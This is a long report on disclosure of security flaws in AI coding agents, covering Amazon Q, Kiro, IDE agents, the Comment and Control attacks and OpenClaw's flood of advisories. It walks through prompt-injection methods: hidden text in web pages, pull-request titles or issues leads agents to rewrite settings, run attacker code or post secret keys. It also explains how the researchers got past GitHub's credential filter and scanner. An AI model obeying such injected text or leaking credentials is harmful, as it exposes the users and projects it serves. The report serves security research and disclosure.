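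A second Amazon Q flaw, like the Copilot flaw, let an attacker run commands. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, fixed it on 17 July and asked Rehberger to delay publishing so it could assign a CVE ID. After four weeks, the day before his post, AWS told him it would not assign one because the attack "first requires system compromise" (Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer*). He couldn't tell what AWS meant. In his demonstration, the developer only had to ask the agent to explain a file.

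AWS published an advisory, *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), on 7 October, nearly three months after the first fix. In it, AWS lists the fixes and thanks the finders but gives no CVE IDs. The advisory also lists Kiro 0.1.42 as affected, although its text gives that version as the one with the fix.

AWS and Rehberger disagree about how an attacker could reach Kiro, AWS's code editor with a built-in agent. AWS wrote that the attack "requires local system access". Rehberger wrote in Embrace The Red's *AWS Kiro* that a remote attacker needed only to control something Kiro read. His account is more convincing, since text from a stranger's project or web page can reach the agent without the stranger having access to the computer. Fishbein (2026) reported such an attack in July, in which hidden text on a web page made Kiro rewrite its MCP settings and run an attacker's code. AWS's 2025 fix had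 added a confirmation step only in Kiro's Supervised mode, so people using Autopilot mode did not get that protection.

AWS has since become more willing to assign CVE IDs to flaws in these products. It issued one for Kiro in January 2026 (AWS, *CVE-2026-0830*, 2026) and two for the software behind Amazon Q in June (AWS, *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958*, 2026). All three concern maliciously crafted project folders, a familiar kind of flaw in code editors, so they don't show that AWS now regards a successful prompt injection as a vulnerability.

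### IDEsaster: one pattern, many records

Ari Marzouk, who also found the Copilot flaw, published a wider study called IDEsaster in December 2025. An IDE, or integrated development environment, is a code editor with tools for building and testing programs. Over six months, Marzouk found more than 30 flaws in AI-assisted IDEs and their add-ons, 24 of which had CVE IDs, according to The Hacker News (2025). Several attack methods worked in some form on every product he tested.

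In these attacks, injected text takes control of the agent, the agent uses a tool that needs no approval, and the tool's action triggers an ordinary feature of the editor. For example, the editor might fetch a web address it finds in a file, which was harmless enough when only the developer wrote the file. Marzouk told The Hacker News that vendors "effectively ignore the base software (IDE) in their threat model" because its features have been there for years.

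The Hacker News' report groups some of the flaws by method:

| What the agent gets the editor to do | Products with a CVE ID | Products without one |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch a web address, leaking data in the request | Cursor (CVE-2025-49150), Roo Code (CVE-2025-53097), JetBrains Junie (CVE-2025-58335) | GitHub Copilot, Kiro, Claude Code |
| Run a program named in the editor's settings | GitHub Copilot (CVE-2025-53773), Cursor (CVE-2025-54130), Roo Code (CVE-2025-53536), Zed (CVE-2025-55012) | Claude Code |
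| Run a program through a workspace file that overrides those settings | GitHub Copilot (CVE-2025-64660), Cursor (CVE-2025-61590), Roo Code (CVE-2025-58372) | None listed |

Three methods produced ten CVE IDs, and the numbers don't indicate which IDs are related. Some of these editors are versions of VS Code and share its code, but the shared feature works as intended. The fault is each vendor's decision to let an agent trigger the feature without asking, so each vendor has its own flaw to fix, with its own CVE ID. Anthropic dealt with the problem in Claude Code by adding a security warning, which leaves the risk with the user, and the problem received no CVE ID.

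A single CVE ID can also cover more than one attack. Rehberger's attack under CVE-2025-53773 used a setting that turns off approvals, while Marzouk's used a setting that names a program to run. According to Marzouk's November 2025 post on X, reproduced by Intruder, he later found a way around Microsoft's fix, which led to CVE-2025-64660. Cursor's flaw with images in diagrams also reappeared under a second ID, CVE-2025-61589, which GCVE's *Cursor* (2025) lists as affecting versions up to 1.6. Differences in CVE counts between products therefore depend partly on how vendors divide up their fixes.

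### Publishing before a fix

The usual objection to publishing an unfixed flaw is that attackers can use the details at once, while users have no update to install. Vendors in this series mostly raised it by asking for time. AWS wanted Rehberger to wait for the CVE ID, and Google asked to see the Jules posts in advance. He sent them a week ahead and had heard nothing about fixes by the time he published (Embrace The Red's *Google Jules*). Anthropic had responded differently to an earlier report about Claude's ability to operate a computer, closing it because a disclaimer already warned of the risk, according to slides in Embrace The Red's *Agentic ProbLLMs* (2025).

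Rehberger answers that people can't protect themselves from a flaw they haven't heard of. Once they know about it, they can keep secrets away from the agent, restrict its internet access or stop using it, without the vendor's help. He also sees publicity as a way to get unresponsive vendors to act, and in one case it seems to have worked. Windsurf acknowledged his report but then didn't answer his questions. After he published his first post about Windsurf, the company told him it would work on fixes but gave no date (Embrace The Red's *Hijacking Windsurf*).

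He gave All Hands AI and Cognition at least four months before publishing, but gave Google between 74 and 84 days for the Jules flaws, less than the 90 that researchers commonly allow. He left the attack text out of that Windsurf post because the flaws were still open. He did include it in the OpenHands post, where omitting it would have achieved little because he had already published the same trick against Claude in October 2024.

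The best argument for a deadline comes from Willison, who noticed that properly fixing most of the unfixed flaws would make the tools much less useful. An agent that can browse the web and run any command is valuable because it can do both. If the vendor won't remove either ability, a researcher who waits for a fix will wait indefinitely, and customers will keep giving the agent their passwords. *Agentic ProbLLMs* (2026), a conference paper on the series, argues that the industry is coming to treat insecure designs as normal while passing responsibility to users.

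### What such sites are good for

A researcher's site is most useful for spotting the same mistake in different products. Rehberger described agents that could rewrite their own settings in Amp, then Copilot, then Kiro, and told readers to look for the pattern elsewhere. When Google released Antigravity, an IDE based on Windsurf, he found problems in it that he had already reported in Windsurf, according to daily.dev's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*. A regular reader of the site would have had good reason to be wary of Antigravity from the first day, but searching the CVE catalogue for "Antigravity" would not have turned up the Windsurf posts.

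The site's coverage depends heavily on Rehberger's time and curiosity. He concentrates on prompt injection in coding agents. To test Devin, he had to pay $500 for a month's access. After August, he went back to posting less often. If a product doesn't appear on the site, it may be safe, or he may not have tested it.

Researchers also have some reason to see their own findings as serious. Rehberger counts the Cursor flaw among a series of "high severity" data leaks. CVE Program's *Cursor's Mermaid Diagram Tool is Vulnerable to an Arbitrary Image Fetch* (2025) gives it a score of only 4.4 (medium), because it treats the attack as complex and needing high privileges. Intruder shows a second score of 7.5 (high), which assumes the opposite on both points. Readers can judge between the two scores because Rehberger published the details. His demonstration needed only a planted file and a developer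 who asked about it, which fits the higher score better.

Many other sites belong to companies that sell security products or services, and some of their posts double as advertising. OX Security reported 94 known vulnerabilities in Cursor and Windsurf, which contained outdated versions of Chromium, the browser software inside them. Old browser code is a problem, but the total doesn't show how many of those flaws an attacker could exploit through a code editor. Consultancies, by contrast, may have to leave out product names. Trail of Bits' *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents* (2025) explains how its staff got past human approval and ran their own code on three agent platforms, but it can't name them. Developers can learn from the mistakes it describes, but users of those platforms can't tell that it concerns them.

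## Comment and Control: bounties paid without a CVE

Many software companies run bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders who report security flaws. A bounty shows that the company accepted the report, but the company can pay it without telling customers about the flaw. By April 2026, Anthropic, Google and GitHub had each paid Aonan Guan, a security engineer, for showing that a stranger could make their coding agents reveal secret keys. *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026) reports that none of the three had assigned a CVE ID or published an advisory.

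### How the attack worked

The agents work with GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs when something happens in a GitHub project. When a stranger proposes a code change (a pull request) or files a bug report or request (an issue), a job can start an agent, which reads the text and acts on it. The job also holds credentials, such as the key for using the model and a token for writing to the project. Guan's *Comment And Control* (2026) describes how an attacker could write a title or comment that made the agent find those credentials and post them on GitHub. The name is a pun on "command and control", the outside servers that attackers normally use to direct hacked computers but didn't need for this attack.

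Guan began with Claude Code Security Review, an Anthropic tool that checks pull requests for security flaws. The tool copied each pull request's title into the agent's prompt unfiltered, set no limits on the agent's tools and gave the agent all of the job's credentials. In Guan's demonstration, Claude published the project's keys in a comment as a "security finding". Guan then tested other agents with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. Gemini CLI Action, Google's tool for handling issues, posted its own key publicly after reading a comment with a section falsely labelled as trusted content.

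GitHub's Copilot agent, which writes code to resolve issues, was harder to attack. GitHub removed credentials from the part of the system where the agent ran commands, scanned the agent's work for leaked keys, and blocked most outside network connections. The researchers got past all three defences because the credentials were still readable elsewhere on the same machine, the scanner missed them when they were disguised, and the network rules allowed traffic to GitHub itself. Someone had to assign the issue to Copilot, but that person wouldn't have seen the malicious instructions because they were in a part of the issue that GitHub doesn't display.

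### The bounties and the replies

Guan reported the Claude flaw in October 2025 through HackerOne, a company that hosts bounty programmes. At first he had only made Claude run a harmless command. Anthropic asked whether the same method could steal credentials, and he showed that it could. In November Anthropic paid him $100 and raised the flaw's severity score from 9.3 to 9.4, both of which count as critical.

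GitHub closed the Copilot report, saying the issue was known and its staff couldn't reproduce it. Guan replied with evidence from Copilot's code that GitHub had built a filter to stop this kind of leak. GitHub reopened the report and paid $500 in March 2026. Guan published his account on 15 April.

Google paid $1,337, according to Guan, one of five finders Google credited. Lyons and SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* give the same figure, but The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* describes the amount as undisclosed.

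| Agent | Bounty | Vendor's position | What the vendor changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | $100 | Critical, but the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection" | Blocked one command and updated the documentation |
| Gemini CLI Action | $1,337 | Accepted the report | Added protective wording to the agent's standing instructions |
| GitHub Copilot agent | $500 | A "previously identified architectural limitation" | No specific fix announced; said it was exploring further restrictions |

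### Users who had pinned an old version

Maintainers of a GitHub project can accept new versions of each action it uses automatically or pin one exact version. Pinning is a sensible precaution against updates that an attacker has tampered with, but it also keeps out security fixes until a maintainer changes the version. Guan told Lyons he was sure that some users had pinned a vulnerable version, and that without an advisory they might never find out.

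Those users had no other obvious way to learn of the problem. The Next Web points out that scanners won't flag a flaw that has no CVE ID, and that security teams have nothing to track without an advisory. Anthropic put a warning in its documentation, but maintainers who had set up the tool months earlier had little reason to reread the instructions.

Updating would have helped less than usual. Anthropic had blocked only one command, and Guan noted that another could reach the same information. He told SecurityWeek that Google had left Gemini's tools unchanged. An advisory would have been most useful for its other advice, such as keeping the agent away from strangers' pull requests, removing tools it didn't need and replacing any keys that might have leaked. Prompt notice also mattered because an attacker could restore an innocent title, close the pull request and delete the agent's comment.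 A maintainer who first heard of the flaw in April might have found little trace of a theft the previous winter.

Not every project was exposed, because GitHub by default withholds credentials from jobs that run on pull requests from outsiders' copies of a project. Some projects override this default. Pinning doesn't apply to the Copilot agent, which GitHub runs on its own computers, but Guan advised Copilot users to look for hidden text in issues they had already assigned to the agent.

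### Possible reasons for not assigning an ID

The three companies didn't answer Lyons's questions, so their replies to Guan and their documentation are the best evidence of their reasons for not assigning CVE IDs. A stranger who obtains a project's keys has harmed its confidentiality, which is one of the harms in the CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability. A vendor that declines to assign a CVE ID therefore has to argue that the weakness isn't in its product, or that a CVE record would serve no purpose.

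Anthropic could blame how people configured the tool and appeal to the CVE exception for well-documented defaults, but that defence is weak for anyone who had already installed the tool when Anthropic updated the relevant documentation, after Guan's report. The documentation now says the tool "should only be used to review trusted PRs" and recommends that maintainers approve jobs for all outside contributors. Limiting the tool to trusted pull requests also excludes those from strangers, where checking for security flaws is most useful.

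GitHub argued that it already knew about the problem, but the CVE definition doesn't exclude flaws the vendor knows about. A better argument is that language models are known to follow instructions in text they read, and no vendor can reliably prevent this. Guan himself writes that the prompt injection here "is not a bug", because the agent has to read titles and comments to do its job. The CVE exception for imperfect detection techniques would cover GitHub's scanner for leaked keys, and arguably Google's safety instructions to Gemini. It wouldn't cover GitHub's credential filter, which failed because the credentials were still readable elsewhere on the machine, a flaw GitHub could fix without changing the model.

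Another possible reason for not issuing a CVE ID is that a tool is experimental, though this reason appears in none of the replies that Guan published. The CVE definition has no exemption for early releases, and Google later issued a CVE ID for a different flaw in the same Gemini action. That flaw affected versions before 0.1.22, a number that suggests an early release.

The CVE rules call for an ID even after a vendor has shipped a fix, though the vendor might see no need for one. People who have pinned an old version need the record most at that point, because they have a newer version to move to. GitHub couldn't cite a fix as a reason to skip the record, since it was still looking for ways to restrict access to the credentials.

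The Claude flaw has the strongest case for a CVE ID because Anthropic distributed the software, rated the flaw critical and changed the code. The case for the Gemini flaw is more debatable. The researchers mainly got the model to ignore its safety instructions, and Google responded by adding more instructions, but the attack still left a key where anyone could read it.

A vendor's classification of a report doesn't determine whether the flaw gets a CVE ID. flyingpenguin's *Anthropic All Thumbs in Attack on the Security Industry*, a blog post highly critical of Anthropic, describes three other flaws in Claude Code that let attackers run commands. All three received CVE IDs, although Anthropic's disclosure programme had closed two of the reports as informational.

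### What vendors' reporting policies cover

Most AI vendors' policies don't specify how they would treat a report like Guan's. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Woods and Li, 2025) examined 264 AI vendors from product lists in nine categories by Gartner, a market research company. It found 168 policies or contact notices by searching the vendors' websites, bounty platforms and a standard file that many sites use for security contacts.

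They then split the text about AI flaws into 422 passages and labelled each by theme. To test the method, two researchers independently labelled the same 100 randomly chosen passages. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.816, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The first author labelled the rest. The team also compared archived versions of the policies to see how they had changed since 2018.

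| Vendor's approach to AI-specific flaws | Vendors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses them and gives some way to report them | 46 | 17% |
| Accepts security reports but doesn't mention AI flaws | 115 | 44% |
| Explicitly excludes them | 7 | 3% |
| Has no channel for any security report | 96 | 36% |

Piao and colleagues group the last two rows as "restrictive", which makes open rejection look more common than it is. A company without a security contact may never have considered AI flaws. The first row also makes vendors look more generous than they are, because eight of the 46 send AI reports to a separate channel that pays nothing.

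Among policies that mention AI flaws, whether a flaw is in scope depends heavily on how it is described. Unauthorised access to data was in scope in all nine mentions, prompt injection in ten of 14, jailbreaking in three of 11 and hallucination in one of seven. Comment and Control is a prompt injection that ends in unauthorised access to data, so a vendor could reasonably classify it as either.

When vendors explained an exclusion, they most often cited a lack of demonstrated impact (eight vendors) or said the model was behaving as expected (seven). Five said such problems couldn't be reproduced reliably, four said the risk was low, and two said they couldn't patch them. In its first reply to Guan, GitHub combined several of these reasons, calling the problem known, impossible to reproduce and not a significant risk.

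Anthropic, Google and GitHub's owner, Microsoft, were among the nine vendors whose policies did most to encourage AI reports. Cursor's policy didn't mention AI flaws, but Cursor had published an advisory for a prompt injection that let an attacker run code. A vendor's bounty policy therefore doesn't reliably predict whether it will warn its users. The study covers only written policies up to August 2025, so it doesn't measure how often vendors publish the flaws they pay for.

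### Similar flaws that received CVE IDs

In August 2026, Elad Meged of the security company Novee presented related attacks at the Black Hat security conference. He had tested Anthropic's Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex on the vendors' own GitHub projects, using default settings. Witts (2026) points out in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* that the vendors therefore couldn't blame users for misconfiguring the agents.

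Meged found three ways to attack Claude Code's GitHub Action, each after Anthropic fixed the one before. One relied on the agent's ability to read files outside the project. According to *Elad Meged (Novee Security)*, an attendee's notes on the talk, Anthropic replied that this was outside its threat model and that the check he bypassed was never meant as a security barrier, but that it would be interested in a way to steal data. Meged found one, and when Anthropic fixed that, he found another. Microsoft also found that the action could expose a job's secrets when it processed untrusted material.

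CVE Program's *Claude Code* (2026), the record for CVE-2026-54316, covers only the last of Meged's methods. Claude Code could fetch any page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, without asking permission. An attacker could use the site's public download counts to receive data from the agent. The record lists versions from 0.2.54 up to, but not including, 2.1.163 as affected and gives a score of 6.0 (medium). GitHub published the record on 23 June, six days after the advisory date in GitLab's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026). Meged published his findings in late July, so people who watched CVE records learned of this flaw about a month before those who followed the news.

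The record treats prompt injection as a condition of the attack, since an attacker has to get Claude Code to read untrusted text. The vulnerability is the overly broad list of approved web addresses, which Anthropic could correct. By the same reasoning, the vulnerability in Claude Code Security Review would be its unrestricted access to tools and credentials. That flaw scored 9.4, so severity doesn't explain why it has no CVE number while the Hugging Face flaw has one.

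Google's record took longer to appear. OSV's *Gemini CLI* (2026) dates the GitHub advisory to 24 April, nine days after Guan went public. Google Cloud, acting as its own CNA, published the matching CVE-2026-12537 exactly two months later, with the maximum score of 10. The advisory describes problems with how Gemini CLI trusts project folders and enforces its list of permitted tools. The description in CVE Program's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026) mentions only a malicious settings file, though the record links to the advisory.

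Neither record describes Guan's attacks. A project using an old version of the Gemini action might still get an alert for CVE-2026-12537, and updating would probably bring in Google's earlier changes too. Claude Code Security Review is separate from Claude Code, so the record for CVE-2026-54316 wouldn't prompt the review tool's users to update it.

The Codex flaw let an agent with few permissions write instructions to a file that an agent with more permissions would later follow. OpenAI separated the two stages in its own project and documented the file as untrusted. *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) lists no CVE ID for the flaw. The flaw was in OpenAI's setup of its own project, so it may fall outside the company's policy of assigning CVE IDs to flaws in software it distributes. Underhill notes that other organisations with similar setups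 may still be vulnerable.

### Anthropic becomes a CNA

Anthropic became a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) on 28 July 2026. Its scope covers software, services and open-source projects that it develops, maintains or distributes, according to Callahan's *Anthropic’s CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery*. That includes Claude Code Security Review. Because the scope includes services, Anthropic can also assign CVE IDs to flaws in hosted products, which OpenAI generally doesn't do.

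The scope doesn't cover flaws that Anthropic finds in other people's software. Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 such findings to maintainers by 2 November, and the CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets out a separate role for this kind of research.

As a CNA, Anthropic must follow the CVE rules on assigning IDs and publishing records, but those rules recommend but do not require that it disclose a serious flaw.

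If Guan reported the Claude flaw today, Anthropic could still pay him and publish nothing. He could request a CVE ID outside the bounty programme and dispute a refusal. He could also publish his findings first, which would start the 72-hour limit on Anthropic's first claim to assign the ID. GitHub and Google were already CNAs when they paid him, and neither assigned a CVE ID.

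## OpenClaw: advisories published faster than CVE numbers

Unlike the three companies that paid Guan, OpenClaw's maintainers published advisories freely, faster than CVE numbers could be assigned. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and instruct through messaging services such as Telegram, Discord and Slack. It can run commands, read files, control a browser and send messages. It came out in November 2025 and became very popular in January 2026.

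OpenClaw's popularity also attracted security researchers. In the first three weeks of its rise, the maintainers published more than 200 GHSAs, only some of which had CVE IDs, as Gooding (2026) reports in *OpenClaw Advisory Surge Highlights Gaps Between GHSA and CVE Tracking*. Maintainers can publish a GHSA on their own, but to get a CVE ID they have to send a request to a CNA, fill in more details and wait, which becomes a large burden with 200 flaws.

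### VulnCheck calls dibs

In late February VulnCheck asked to take on 170 OpenClaw advisories that had no CVE ID. The company, which sells information about vulnerabilities, said customers had been asking about them. Caitlin Condon, its vice-president of research, wanted the flaws to have CVE IDs before attackers exploited them. VulnCheck had already written to two maintainers. One didn't respond, and the other replied, "GHSA's are fine at this stage, thanks."

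The request went through "Dibs", an experimental procedure in which a CNA tells other CNAs that it intends to assess a flaw and perhaps assign an ID. According to minutes of the CVE Board (2025), the procedure is for well-known public flaws that still lack an ID, sometimes while attackers are already using them. When several CNAs have a scope broad enough to act, each may say another should act, or two may assign IDs to the same flaw (a collision). By November 2025, the procedure had settled more than ten cases.

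MITRE, acting as a Top-Level Root, rejected VulnCheck's request. It replied that a CNA calls dibs on a particular vulnerability, and that many GHSAs from one supplier were no reason to "categorize a Supplier, instead of a vulnerability, as 'hot.'" VulnCheck accepted that a mass request was probably the wrong format.

MITRE had a point, because a CNA has to decide whether each flaw meets the definition of a vulnerability, and OpenClaw's advisories varied a lot. Some titles described "hardening", which can mean extra protection where nothing was clearly broken. One advisory concerned a script that only OpenClaw's own developers run, yet its CVE record has a score of 8.6 (high). But other CNAs would have known from a bulk claim to leave those 170 flaws alone, and avoiding collisions is half the purpose of the procedure.

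### How many flaws have CVE IDs now

After the refusal, VulnCheck could still assign CVE numbers to the flaws one at a time, because OpenClaw had no CNA of its own. GCVE (2026) shows that VulnCheck reserved CVE-2026-28475, for a flaw in how OpenClaw checks a secret token, on 27 February and published the record on 5 March. The *OpenClaw CVE & Security Advisory Tracker* (2026) lists 46 OpenClaw records published that day. Most have titles in the same style as CVE-2026-28475, so VulnCheck probably assigned nearly all of them.

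OpenClaw's own page listed 255 advisories on 10 March. By 11 March the tracker's table held 81 published CVE records, so someone watching only CVE records would have seen just under a third of the advisories.

CVE assignments have since largely caught up. Radical Notion, a website that compiles CVE data, counts 680 records with OpenClaw as the vendor. *Agents on the Patch Path* (Segal, Segal et al., 2026) found that GitHub had reviewed 629 OpenClaw advisories by 23 September. Most of VulnCheck's 170 have therefore probably received CVE IDs, though the two totals don't cover exactly the same software. However, Kodem's *openclaw vulnerabilities* lists several high-severity flaws that have only a GHSA identifier, including one that let some Telegram commands skip the sender check.

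VulnCheck was still assigning CVE IDs in June, when it published the record for CVE-2026-53825 (GCVE, 2026). Another flaw, which exposed files through a badly checked path, got its number through the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys vulnerabilities from researchers and reports them to vendors (GCVE, 2026).

For most flaws, the remaining problem is a delay before the CVE record appears. CVE-2026-28475 had been public for 18 days when its record appeared, and CVE-2026-53825 for about two weeks. The flaw in CVE-2026-41404 became public on 31 March, and its data in GCVE (2026) date from four weeks later. None of OpenClaw's CVEs is in KEV, but KEV lists only flaws with CVE IDs, so it can't show whether attackers took advantage of the delay.

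### What was wrong with the software

Two studies analyzed the advisories in bulk. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) covers 470 advisories from 31 January to 15 April. A coordinated audit produced the first 73 by 16 February. Another 150 followed in the last twelve days of February, while the maintainers were still merging fixes from the audit, and 247 more by mid-April. The researchers sorted each advisory by the part of OpenClaw an attacker would reach, and used the code changes that fixed the flaws. They had sorted 190 advisories the same way in February.

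| Part of OpenClaw | February | April | Share in April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway, which connects the other parts and checks who is calling | 40 | 121 | 26% |
| Connections to messaging services | 35 | 119 | 25% |
| Filter that decides which commands may run | 46 | 77 | 16% |
| Handover from the model's decision to a tool | 40 | 69 | 15% |
| Sandbox meant to contain the agent | 17 | 39 | 8% |
| Plugins and skills (add-on instructions) | 7 | 28 | 6% |
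| Text the model reads | 5 | 11 | 2% |
| Other | 0 | 6 | 1% |

Only 11 advisories concern the text the model reads, which is where prompt injection enters. That figure understates the problem because maintainers mostly write advisories about faults they can repair. Injected text can also be the first step in an attack on another part, for instance by getting the agent to issue a command that the filter wrongly allows.

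Many of the advisories repeat a few mistakes. OpenClaw connects to 15 messaging services, and each connection has its own code for checking whether the sender is on the owner's list of approved people. Several relied on display names or usernames, which a stranger can change to match an approved one. Each connection needed its own fix, so the same mistake led to several advisories. The command filter had a similar weakness because it checked commands by their text, and researchers kept finding other ways to write a forbidden command. One of those flaws, CVE-2026-28363, has a score of 9.9, the highest in the March table.

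Severity scores for individual flaws can also understate the risk of the flaws combined. Suwansathit and colleagues describe three flaws, each rated moderate or high in its advisory, that together would let an attacker without a login run commands on the owner's computer. A team that read only the critical advisories would have missed all three.

In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected all 602 advisories that OpenClaw published from 31 January to 15 May. To find the faulty code, they looked for the change that fixed each flaw. GitHub's interface for advisories doesn't supply those changes, but OSV often does. They recovered fixes for 472 advisories (78 per cent) but not for the other 130. They dropped a further 26 because the changed files contained no JavaScript or TypeScript, the languages their tools could scan.

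Of the remaining 446 advisories, 12 were critical, 134 high, 250 medium and 50 low. The most common weakness, with 77 advisories, was incorrect authorisation (CWE-863), in which a program lets someone do something they have no right to do. The next most common were path traversal (31), which lets an attacker reach files outside the permitted folder, command injection (30), and server-side request forgery (20), in which an attacker makes the program send requests to addresses the attacker chooses. These weaknesses all predate AI agents, but they matter more in OpenClaw because it has access to its owner's files, passwords and command line.

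Zhang and colleagues then used the advisories to test two popular code scanners, Semgrep and CodeQL. With their standard security rules, the two together flagged 68 of the 217 flaws published from 1 April onwards. The researchers wrote new rules based only on the 229 earlier advisories, and these raised Semgrep's share of the later flaws from 22 to 67 per cent and CodeQL's from 14 to 75 per cent. The scoring was generous, because it counted any warning in a file changed by the fix as a success. When the researchers ran the new rules on OpenClaw's current code and checked 50 warnings by hand, only six were real problems. The rules are decent at showing a reviewer where to look, but their warnings are unreliable. Outsiders could write these rules only because the maintainers had published so much about the flaws rather than fixing them silently.

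### Problems that never became advisories

Advisories describe faults in the code, but many owners got into trouble because of how they had set OpenClaw up. In *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) searched for such cases in more than 25,000 Reddit posts from January to July and in 358 security-labelled issues on OpenClaw's GitHub page. Two language models picked out 1,218 possibly relevant posts, which people then read. The researchers kept 162 posts and 180 issues, 43 of which were still open.

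One post describes an installation with an exposed gateway, a disabled sandbox, passwords stored in plain text and too little logging to show what the agent had done. In another, the owner worries that the agent could read configuration files containing secret keys. The researchers show how an ordinary request to debug a project could lead the agent to include those keys in its reply. A software update can't correct an owner's settings, although better defaults could help.

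Across the posts and issues, the researchers assigned 521 weakness labels of 59 types, mostly for poor access control, exposed data, injection and unsafe execution. The labels record what people reported, and nobody confirmed that each problem was exploitable. The study may also have missed relevant posts. The researchers found none among 200 they checked that both models had rejected, but a sample that small can't rule out a few hundred among nearly 24,000.

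The comments yielded 543 suggestions for protecting an installation, including giving the agent fewer permissions, running it on an isolated machine, restricting its network access and approving risky actions by hand. Owners can take these steps before anyone has found the next flaw, whereas the usual advice in an advisory is to update.

### Why the totals disagree

Each source gives a different count of OpenClaw's vulnerabilities. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper from August, reports "100+" advisories and "10+" CVEs for the first five months after the project became famous, but notes that other sources reached larger totals using different counting rules.

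| Source | What it counts | Up to | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gooding | Advisories on OpenClaw's own page | 10 March 2026 | 255 |
| *OpenClaw CVE & Security Advisory Tracker* | Published CVE records | 11 March | 81 in its table, 11 in the heading above it |
| Suwansathit and colleagues | Advisories against OpenClaw | 15 April | 470 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Advisories published by the project | 15 May | 602 |
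| *ASTELD* | Entries in public trackers | First five months | 100+ advisories, 10+ CVEs |
| Segal and colleagues | Advisories GitHub has reviewed | 23 September | 629 |
| Radical Notion | CVE records with OpenClaw as vendor | Undated | 680 |

Part of the difference comes from GitHub's two levels of advisory. Maintainers publish a repository advisory on their project's page, where it appears at once. GitHub's staff then check it, match it to a package and add it to the central GitHub Advisory Database. A count from the project's page is therefore higher than one from the database while advisories await review. The table's May figure comes from the project's page and its September figure from the database, which had a long queue by then, so the difference of 27 likely understates the number of new advisories.

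Duplicate advisories, by contrast, inflate the totals. On 24 April an advisory appeared in the central database about a flaw in OpenClaw's remote set-up that could let an attacker capture login details. The project had already published its own advisory for the same flaw, and the newer one is now marked as withdrawn, as GitLab's *GHSA-gv2f-q4wp-fvh5* (2026) shows. The duplicate links to a CVE record and to VulnCheck's notice, so GitHub probably imported it from the CVE record without recognising that the flaw already had an advisory. If so, some flaws received a second GHSA as a result of the effort to give each one a CVE number. Corgea, which sells code-scanning tools, still lists entries headed "Duplicate Advisory" among OpenClaw's vulnerabilities, so anyone who counts the entries in its list will count those flaws twice.

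The product has also had three names. It began as Clawdbot, became Moltbot in January 2026 after a trademark dispute, and became OpenClaw on 29 January. Radical Notion's *openclaw clawdbot Vulnerabilities* lists ten CVE records still under the name Clawdbot. Other records list a component as the product. The record for a flaw in the connection to Nextcloud Talk, a chat service, lists the product as "nextcloud-talk", so a search for the product "OpenClaw" would miss it even though the vendor is correct.

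Jerry Gamblin, a security engineer and founder of RogoLabs, used OpenClaw to write the tracker to deal with this. Every hour it collects advisories from the project's page, the central GitHub database and the CVE Program's files, and matches GHSAs to CVE IDs. It includes advisories that haven't reached the central database and lists search terms covering all three names. Gamblin later added the version that fixed each flaw, after other researchers pointed out that readers might mistake the number of advisories for the number of unfixed flaws. The tracker has some errors, such as the heading that gives a count of 11 above a table of 81. It also gives CVE-2026-27009 and CVE-2026-27485 the same title, about malicious scripts in a web page, although the second has the weakness type for following file links.

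### One flaw under three names

CVE-2026-25253 was among the first OpenClaw flaws to get a CVE number. When the owner clicked a link that specified a server, OpenClaw connected to that server without asking and sent it the token that proves the owner's identity. Whoever made the link could then use the token to take over the agent, with no further action by the owner. The flaw's severity score is 8.8 (high).

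OpenClaw's page lists the flaw as GHSA-g8p2-7wf7-98mq, fixed in version 2026.1.29. The CVE record came out on 1 February. Its product field is "OpenClaw" and its description mentions all three of the project's names, so a person searching for any of them will find it. But the record's package address, which some tools use to match installed software, still points to "clawdbot" on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, so a tool that looks up only "openclaw" in that field would miss the record. The old name is defensible, because the project was changing its name when the fix came out and most vulnerable copies would have had the old one.

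The same release fixed another flaw, CVE-2026-24763, whose record came out a day later with "clawdbot" as both vendor and product. An owner who searched for OpenClaw by product name would therefore find only the first flaw in the CVE records, and neither in KEV.

The later record for CVE-2026-28475 is tidier, and GCVE shows what each organisation added to it. VulnCheck supplied the package's new name and the CPE entry that many scanners need. The NVD copied the record within 17 minutes. VulnCheck had scored the flaw 4.8 (medium) under CVSS 3.1, but the NVD's analyst judged that an attacker couldn't alter any data and scored it 3.7 (low). Four days after publication, CISA added that it knew of no exploitation. Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux, recorded that its own product wasn't affected. So a CVE ID brings assessments from other organisations, which a GHSA alone may lack.

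### GitHub's review queue

Dependabot, the GitHub tool that warns developers about vulnerable packages in their projects, sends alerts only for advisories that GitHub has reviewed. A developer whose project depends on OpenClaw may therefore not be warned about a flaw if GitHub hasn't reviewed its advisory. Dependabot doesn't alert people who install OpenClaw on their own computers, because it checks only projects on GitHub.

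*Characterizing and Modeling the GitHub Security Advisories Review Pipeline* (Segal, Segal and colleagues, 2026) found that, as of August 2025, GitHub had reviewed 23,563 of 288,604 advisories in the central database, or 8.2 per cent. Gooding cites an estimate by researchers at UC Irvine that clearing the unreviewed entries would take 95 years at the pace of early 2024.

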